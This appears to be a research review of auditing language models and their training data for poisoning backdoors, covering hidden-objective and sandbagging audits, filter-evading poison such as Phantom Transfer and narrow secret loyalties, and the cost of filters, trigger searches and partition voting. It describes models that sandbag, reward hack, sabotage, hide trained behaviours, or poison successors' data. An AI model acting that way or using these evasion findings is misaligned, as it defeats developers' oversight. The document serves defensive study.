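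### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues prove that a defender can neutralize a backdoor without finding it in tasks whose correct answers follow a known mathematical structure. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

so a defender who suspects input x can choose r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract. The model never receives x itself. If it is accurate on almost all random inputs, the result is probably right even when x contains a trigger. Nobody knows a comparable identity for open-ended text, so the defense doesn't carry over to chatbots.

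Experiments on language models show that deleting the trace of a backdoor isn't enough to remove it. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight used to compute the statistic, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Matsuoka cites better results for targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke a bad behavior while training the model not to show it. The method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, though the defender still has to decide which behavior to provoke.

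Mahmoud and colleagues try to prevent the backdoor from forming. During fine-tuning, they block the features their backdoors had in common, so the model can't easily use them to learn a new one. They report that this greatly reduced attack success without requiring trigger phrases or poisoned samples. A developer could use this method when fine-tuning on data from an outside contractor, but it is not designed for a backdoor the model already learned in pretraining.

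## Studies that tried both audits on the same models

To compare the two audits fairly, researchers have to give auditors the same suspect models and vary only what the auditors can examine. Few studies have done this. Those that measured detection rates used fine-tuning to implant the behavior, so their results may not apply to behaviors implanted during pretraining.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group implants a behavior in a model, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

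When a team wins the auditing game with several tools, the win alone doesn't show how much each tool helped. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that two kinds of tool were key to winning: interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals, and semantic search, which finds training examples by their meaning. So the training data helped even when the auditor could also look inside the model. DAIR.AI's summary says the agent won in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of several runs. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors.

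Games are better at exposing a method's weaknesses than at measuring its recall. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The researchers say that one team and ten models are too few to estimate detection rates. They also tried several of their more promising methods only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming. They think people are still better at detection than auditing agents.

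*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure that Anthropic uses on its own models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. With only five models, the results are compatible with a recall as low as 37% and a false-positive rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner.

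### The same fine-tuning jobs, with different tools

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A malicious customer can use this service to remove a model's safety training, and the company wants to detect this before the new model goes into use. The company has the customer's dataset, the fine-tuned model and the original.

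The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight known attacks and five benign datasets. In every attack, each training example looked harmless by itself. Some attacks taught the model to answer harmful questions written in a cipher, and one implanted a backdoor. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how many audits of malicious models flagged the model when the researchers set the score threshold to allow a given false-positive rate.

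| Tools | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard test with 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions, and a harmful-request test the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
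| The previous row's tools, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own, even though the agent could compare the suspect model with a clean original. Most of the attacks show their effect only when a request has the right form, such as being written in the cipher or containing the backdoor's trigger, and the agent had no way to guess that form.

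In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model didn't understand the question, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. With the training data alone, the agent would have had unreadable text and no proof of harm. Egler and colleagues report that reading the data was much less effective for ciphers, a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were malicious, and data with no visible connection to the behavior.

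The exact percentages are unstable. Adding data summaries to the tools in the fifth row lowered recall at 1% false positives to 4.2%, and then adding the ability to run code raised it to 56.2%. A 1% rate here means one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign datasets, so a few high scores for one dataset can change the result greatly. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, suggests that the training data alone was about as informative as any combination. The combinations did better mainly at identifying some attacks confidently enough to avoid false alarms.

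Even the full set of tools, which gave the best result, would produce about 18 false alarms for every malicious fine-tuning job it caught if one job in 1,000 were malicious. The true ratio may be lower, because the benign datasets deliberately included hard cases, such as insecure code written for teaching. The agent had no access to weights or activations, so the comparison leaves out model audits that examine a model's internals.

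### Auditing without the training data

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of model audits, but none with access to the training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They implanted the behaviors by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

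An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behavior at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with help | 51.6% |
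| Chat and invented user messages, with help | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with help | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model helped by writing many varied prompts. With prefilled answers, the auditor writes the beginning of the audited model's reply and lets that model finish it. In the other two methods, the audited model writes the user's side of a conversation or continues a piece of plain text. Without the second model's help, all three methods did about as well as ordinary chat.

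Two of these methods probably work partly by recovering training data. One model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent had this model invent user messages, the model wrote messages from Anthropic researchers, because its training conversations had contained them. The agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it, while ordinary chat rarely revealed it. The second method, text completion, worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded over 80% of the time. Microsoft's scanner also uses models' tendency to reproduce training data to find fixed triggers.

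The methods were much less effective on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use a model's internals helped with some models trained on documents, but lowered the agent's success on models with the stronger training.

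Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic published in 2025, automates this kind of questioning. One AI model turns short instructions into long conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of the 50 most notable conversations for each model. The agent then asked roughly a third as many questions of its own and often pursued Petri's suggestions instead. The summaries helped it recognize some behaviors but made it worse at recognizing others. It recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 without Petri. The researchers had used Petri's default instructions, which mostly test for high-stakes sabotage, so more varied instructions might have worked better.

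These success rates aren't comparable with the recall figures of Egler and colleagues. The agent started with the information that every model had a hidden behavior, and there were no clean models it could wrongly flag. Many of the behaviors also appear in ordinary conversation, so they are easier to find than a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Poison that a reader can recognize

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried both audits on a behavior that rarely appears in ordinary conversation. Their models encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already holds extreme views in that politician's favor. Poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the fine-tuning data, and ordinary conversations made up the rest. The resulting models showed the behavior in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations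 that met the conditions.

For the data audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning they were from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table are not in the paper and are based on the assumption that each sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Approximate recall | Approximate false-positive rate |
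|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 48% | 2.1% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 32% | 2.1% |

Lamerton and Roger note that the screening's precision falls as the poison gets rarer. The rating model may not be getting worse, though, because it gave the top score to two ordinary conversations in every sample while the number of poisoned ones fell. The researchers argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But a clean dataset would also produce flags at this rate, so someone would have to read the flagged conversations, which is easy in a fine-tuning set where the poison openly encourages violence.

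Filtering out poisoned documents would be much harder in pretraining. A filter with 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, run on 410 million documents of which 250 were poisoned, would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 8.2 million clean ones. It would miss about 150 poisoned documents, a number in the untested range between 100 and 250.

The model audits failed almost completely. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques, including direct questions and prefilled answers, and varied what the auditor knew. None revealed the loyalty in any trained model until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, even when the auditor knew the conditions that triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on a model trained without the added ordinary conversations, but in no more than 3.3% on the three models above.

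Petri did no better, setting off the behavior three times in 300 conversations with those three models, each time with instructions that specified both the politician and the conditions. When Petri had the same instructions, the smallest model in the study gave responses that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before it had any poisoned training. An auditor who saw only the poisoned version could easily have mistaken ordinary misbehavior for the implanted loyalty.

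The data audit was clearly more useful here, but its task was easier because the implanted behavior was visible in the training examples. The researchers didn't try methods that read weights or activations, and they warn that their screening might miss less obvious poison.

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

*Phantom Transfer* describes poison of this less obvious kind. A model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, writes short answers to everyday requests, and the attacker removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference. The remaining answers look ordinary, yet a model fine-tuned on them often picks up the same preference, even if the two models come from different companies.

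The researchers first checked their filters on older kinds of poison. One filter looks for words unusually common in the dataset, and the other has an AI model judge the samples. Both caught every sample containing a planted trigger word and every sample in a dataset that gives a model Hitler's personality. The judge also caught all the samples in three other attacks, although for these it had a description of what to look for. The word filter missed every sample in one of those attacks, a dataset about Israeli dishes.

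On the new poison, neither filter flagged more than 6% of the samples, even when the defender knew the target and exactly how the attack worked. Without that knowledge, the judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. These rates are low partly because the attacker had already used the same AI model as the defender to discard suspicious samples. A different or stronger judge might do better.

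The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the filtered data and asked it 50 questions about its favorite person, country or other thing. The table gives the share of answers that named the attacker's target.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| AI judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
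| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on this poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. In this model, rewriting cut the rate by at least half for three of the four targets, though the paper describes its effect as marginal. Rewriting had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, and it didn't reliably stop the attack in either model.

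The outlier filters' failure is not very surprising, because the datasets in these tests were wholly poisoned and the filters had no clean majority to compare samples with. Any data left after filtering was still 100% poisoned. The table therefore doesn't show how these filters would perform if the same samples made up a small part of a normal dataset.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers used a dataset that was half clean and half poisoned to build a backdoor that makes a model favor Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. The backdoor survived both rewriting and the judge that was told about the attack. However, half is still far more than an outsider could poison in a pretraining corpus.

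### What the model audits noticed

The researchers also audited the trained models. They asked each model questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong with the answers. They also ran Petri, which scored each model from 0 to 10 on how much attention its behavior needed. The table compares models that always favor Reagan with models that have the conditional backdoor.

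| Model | Direct questions raised suspicion: constant preference | Direct questions raised suspicion: conditional | Petri score: constant preference | Petri score: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Simple questions thus exposed a constant preference that no filter had caught. But the 30% rate for the clean model limits what an auditor can conclude. If one model in 100 were poisoned, a suspicious verdict would raise the probability that a given model was poisoned from 1% to only about 3%. The judge also often failed to identify what was wrong. Its explanations for the two OpenAI models and Gemma-3 mentioned Reagan between 0% and 40% of the time, and those for OLMo-2 never did.

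Petri scored most of the poisoned models close to the clean one. Its results improved slightly when the researchers told it to look for favoritism. The poisoned models then scored from 4.0 to 6.4, compared with 4.5 for the clean model, but GPT-4.1 still scored lower than the clean model.

Direct questions worked less well on the conditional backdoor, as expected, since they didn't mention Reagan. For three of the four models, suspicion fell to about the level of the clean model. Gemma-3 was an exception that isn't visible in the averages. It raised suspicion 80% of the time, compared with 10% for its clean counterpart, and it is the only model in the table with a clean counterpart from the same family. But the judge never concluded that Gemma-3 had a backdoor and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, so an auditor would have had a reason to look further but no idea where to look.

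The researchers suggest auditing with access to the model's internals next, for example by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning.

### Few documents or invisible ones

Neither this study nor the one about 250 documents demonstrates that a handful of undetectable documents could compromise a frontier model. The documents that Souly and colleagues used contained gibberish that a filter could find. *Phantom Transfer* used tens of thousands of samples, though these were almost undetectable to filters.

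The attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, so their number can't simply be reduced. Using 2,000 poisoned samples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Poisoning 40% of the 260-billion-token corpus used by Souly and colleagues would take 104 billion tokens, compared with 420,000 for their backdoor. A lower percentage might still have some effect, and the relationship could change at that scale, but an outsider who posts comments on web pages could not produce anywhere near 104 billion tokens.

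A plausible reason for the difference is that each poisoned sample carries only a faint signal. Clean data does little to counteract what the model learns about a rare trigger phrase, because the phrase appears in no other document. A slight preference in the wording of everyday answers is easier to dilute, because the data contains many other everyday answers. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers haven't identified which features of the text carry the preference.

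The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied behaved more like an ordinary backdoor. When they cut the poisoned share to a quarter but still showed the model poisoned conversations about 48,000 times, the behavior stayed about as strong. But 48,000 is far more than 250, and these were the conversations that an AI model could often recognize. In the same training setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply needed fewer than 900 samples to work every time.

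None of these studies combines a small number of poisoned documents with poison that filters can't recognize. *Winter Soldier* comes closest because its poison made up so little of the pretraining data, but a filter might still flag the poisoned text even though it doesn't contain the secret sequence. A combined attack may be possible, particularly for a simple behavior, but so far there is only evidence for each half separately.

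## Choosing and ordering the audits for a frontier training run

A developer would usually have enough computing time to run nearly every audit described so far on the same training run. People to check what the audits flag and money to repeat a training run that went wrong are scarcer, so those two limits should determine which audits come first.

### What the audits cost in computing

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Running a finished model takes about 2, since there are no weights to update. If a filter with F parameters reads all D tokens of a corpus before a model with P parameters trains on them, its cost as a share of training is

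2FD / 6PD = F / (3P)

The size of the corpus cancels out, so only the relative size of the two models matters.

| Size of the filter | Training a 13-billion-parameter model | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.6% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 70 billion | 179% | 23% | 2.3% |

A frontier developer can therefore afford a judge model that would be far too expensive for a small developer. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these models P counts only the weights used per token.

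Training often takes more than 6 operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate values to save memory, and the higher total makes any filter's compute a smaller percentage of training. About half the compute for their filter went to generating examples to train its classifier, and that amount need not grow with the corpus. Running the classifier added only about 0.25% to training compute, because a keyword list had already cleared more than 90% of the documents. A developer looking for an unknown trigger has no such list and would have to run the filter on every document or find another first stage that takes little compute.

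For a trigger search, the model's size cancels out instead. If the search runs T tokens through the model, it uses T / (3D) of the training compute. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 strings on 150 prompts. At 50 tokens per prompt, that is 180 million tokens, or 0.02% of the compute for training on 260 billion tokens. The search also has to generate replies and score them. For harmful requests, the researchers scored replies with a 13-billion-parameter classifier. With such a classifier and 100-token replies, the search would use about 0.14% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training compute. Testing a full 128,000-token vocabulary at both ends of the prompt would use about 1.5%.

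Testing every pair of tokens is too expensive. The same 24,000 candidates form 576 million ordered pairs, and processing the prompts alone would cost 5.5 times as much as training the model. A developer with money left should spend it on candidates chosen for a reason, such as fragments that the model leaks, names of public figures, and text from the software in which the model will work.

### How much people would have to read

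A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags a million documents in a clean corpus of a billion. Deleting them all is a small loss. When O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their documents, their model averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% without filtering.

Reading a million flagged documents at one minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and the filter caught every one, about one in every 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

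It makes more sense to delete everything the filter flags and read a random sample of it. Reading 1% would take one person about a month, and the sample would contain at least one of the 250 poisoned documents with a probability of

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

If the filter had caught only 150 of them, the probability would be 78%. Without such a sample, the developer might block an attack and never know about it, and the attacker could try again before the next crawl. The reader must still recognize the poison, which is easy if it is gibberish but much harder if it is a fluent product recommendation.

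A security company can't delete training data as freely as a language-model developer can, because losing files can cause more false alarms. Severi and colleagues point out that each false alarm interferes with a customer's work and usually needs a prompt investigation. Verified clean files are also scarce, whereas a language-model developer who deletes a web page by mistake usually has many substitutes.

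### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer might prefer a mathematical guarantee to a filter with uncertain recall. The voting defense mentioned among the malware ensembles offers such a guarantee for classifiers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, using a number computed from each sample's contents to assign it to a part. It then trains one model on each part and combines the k models' predictions by vote.

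An added sample can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is safe against

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

added samples, rounded down, less one in some cases where a tie would go to the runner-up. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee more than k/2. With 500 parts, 250 poisoned samples could force a tie. With 501, the original answer would still win by 251 votes to 250. An attacker who alters existing documents can affect two parts with each one, the part that loses the original and the part that receives the new version, so surviving 250 altered documents would take 1,001 parts.

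Splitting the training data into more parts leaves each model less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70% with 50 parts, 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000. The guarantee also weakened, because poorly trained models disagree more. With 50 parts, it covered half of the images against nine added or removed samples, but with 250 parts it covered half against only five. (Severi and colleagues, in their 2024 summary of the method, give the figure of nine for 250 parts.) The method works much better when an attacker can change only the labels, since every model can then learn from all the unlabeled images. That advantage doesn't carry over to pretraining text, which has no labels.

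Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens into 501 parts would leave each model about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full corpus is enough for 13 billion. A vote among 501 models that small would not produce a useful assistant. If the developer kept all 501 models at 13 billion parameters, each would be severely undertrained, and every answer would take 501 times as much compute.

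Splitting the training data into more parts, with a model for each, need not increase total training time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of parts grew. They trained 16 narrow image classifiers in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide classifier, although the 16 took almost six times as long to classify the test images in large batches. They conclude that the number of usable parts depends on how much data there is relative to what the task requires, and a language model requires a great deal.

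Voting on text is also difficult because a vote on the fifth token means little unless all the models have the same first four, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The models must therefore agree on each token before any can continue. Voting on complete answers avoids this wait, but hundreds of models would seldom write the same answer.

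Ghitu and Wicker got a strong guarantee against data poisoning for a narrow task, choosing which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to force a particular wrong choice. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. For ordinary text, plain voting among 20 models trained on preference data guaranteed only about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine.

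These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so if that model had a backdoor, they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

A better general guarantee may not exist. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) avoids training many models, but even in the simplest case it requires four times as much computation as standard training, which few developers would accept for a frontier run.

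Splitting the data into fewer parts might still help in practice. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than their guarantee covers, and a vote among 20 models cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. But a filter can get this effect with less loss of training data. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, splitting a corpus into three forces the attacker to reach that number in two of the parts, so an attacker who can predict where each document will go has to plant twice as many. A filter with 50% recall also doubles the number the attacker has to plant, without taking two-thirds of the data away from each model.

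### Which audit comes first

The order of the audits depends on which of the four kinds of attacker the developer is worried about. A frontier developer usually has to consider more than one.

| Attacker | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants web text | Filter the corpus before pretraining | Search the model for triggers, before and after fine-tuning |
| Contractor who supplies fine-tuning data | Have a judge model read every example | Compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning |
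| Insider who controls training | Examine a copy of the weights that the insider can't replace | Check that the recorded data is what the model trained on |
| Supplier of a finished model | Examine the model | Screen any data used to fine-tune it further |

Against an outsider, the filter comes first because finding a backdoor after pretraining may mean repeating a large part of the run. Suppose a reader checks 10,000 of the million flagged documents and finds no poison. At 95% confidence, the million contain at most about 300 recognizable poisoned documents, which the developer has deleted along with the rest. If the filter's recall is 90%, about 33 more could remain in the corpus, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. At 60% recall, about 200 could remain, which might be enough to implant one.

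A developer can therefore make a specific claim only about the kinds of poison on which it measured recall. The threshold of 100 is also uncertain for other behaviors. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and triggering low-stakes behavior.

A trigger search that finds nothing supports only a narrow claim. If a string never produced the behavior on 150 prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts is probably below 2%. The search doesn't rule out strings that the auditor didn't try or behaviors that the scoring ignored.

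A contractor's data is small enough to read in full. If a batch has 100,000 examples of 500 tokens, a judge as large as the 13-billion-parameter model could read it with about 0.006% of the compute used for pretraining, so the developer can run several different judges. Limiting how much each contractor supplies would add little protection, since 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. If both audits are clean, the auditor can say that the judges recognized no poison and that the comparison detected no change from fine-tuning. The judges could still have missed poison that looks like ordinary answers.

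If the attacker could be an insider, the auditor can't assume that the recorded corpus is complete. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes someone who hacks into the pipeline to add untracked training data, which a search of the official corpus would miss. The same attacker might take control of the AI models meant to report the attack, so the auditor should use at least one judge that the insider didn't help build.

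An insider can also train a backdoored model to behave like the original on clean inputs. Hughes and colleagues tried this by penalizing differences between the two models' activations and outputs. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that made the tone negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly failed, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. The method also roughly doubled the compute the attacker needed. These results suggest that the method doesn't always work, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it failing.

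Rerunning part of the training could reveal data missing from the logs. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training because its developers had published the code, checkpoints and optimizer states. With similar records, a second team could rerun a random 1% of the training steps from the logged data and compare the resulting weights with those from the original run. If the insider had scattered 250 extra documents through training, that 1% would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The comparison would work only if training gives exactly the same result when repeated, because small numerical differences could hide the effect of a single document.

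A buyer of a finished model can make only the weakest claim, that certain tests found nothing. Testing cannot rule out the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, so the buyer may get more protection by limiting which tools and accounts the model can use.

### When to go back to the data

The auditor should return to the data as soon as a finding in the model provides something to search for. If a string activates the behavior in the suspect model but not in comparable ones, the auditor should search the whole corpus for that string, which takes almost no compute compared with training, and then check the other data from the same source as any matches.

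If the auditor knows the behavior but not the trigger, the audit should start with the fine-tuning data, because a judge can read all of it. Tracing the behavior through a pretraining corpus with gradients should wait, because it can take about as much compute as another pass through training. If the model has a high suspicion score but the auditor has no behavior or string to look for in the data, the next step should be more tests of the model.

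Repairing the model without correcting the data is risky. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, from their backdoored models. For backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, this cut average attack success from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the tone negative were harder to remove. The heaviest pruning reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing, yet these backdoors worked more often than before.

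Once the developer has removed the poison, it must decide how much training to repeat. For fine-tuning data, it can return to the checkpoint from before the poisoned batch. Pretraining is harder because the first of 250 scattered documents would probably appear within the first 1% of the run. But the hundredth would not appear until about 40% of the way through. Since 100 documents were not enough to implant the gibberish backdoor, the developer might be able to resume from that point with clean data and keep the first 40% of the run. This is speculative, and it would save very little if the attacker planted 10,000 documents, because the hundredth would appear after 1% of training.

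### What developers and official bodies report

The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and mitigations. In slides on the subject, its lead author Vassilev warns that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough and that large-scale poisoning is feasible. An auditor shouldn't plan around that percentage, because the number of documents an attacker needs may hardly grow with the size of the corpus. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but in a corpus a hundred times larger it is about 150,000.

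The 250-document study calls for more research on defenses. *Deep Ignorance* presents data filtering as one layer of protection to combine with others, which is consistent with filtering first and testing the model later. But its evidence concerns a known topic, so it doesn't show that the same filters would stop a backdoor.

Anthropic's published safety cases draw on evidence from both training and the finished model. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case about sabotage partly on the incentives that training creates and partly on alignment tests before deployment. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data, including a red-team exercise against the monitoring of reinforcement learning. The sabotage case and the April update are about risks from misaligned models,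 so they don't show how well Anthropic screens web text for poison planted by outsiders.

The insider could also be an AI model. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) listed poisoning future models' training data among the ways its models could cause catastrophic harm. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a similar scenario, in which a model that secretly serves one person or group automates AI research and passes its loyalty to its successors. A developer whose models write training data or maintain the pipeline should therefore apply the insider checks to that work too.

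Anthropic left contractors out of one of its own risk assessments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later Anthropic report acknowledged that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. After a tip from outside the company, it also confirmed a second failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. The filters were a safeguard against misuse, and their absence isn't evidence that anyone poisoned the training data. But a developer can't audit a source of training data that it has left out of its risk assessment, so it should list every route by which data reaches the model before choosing any of these audits.
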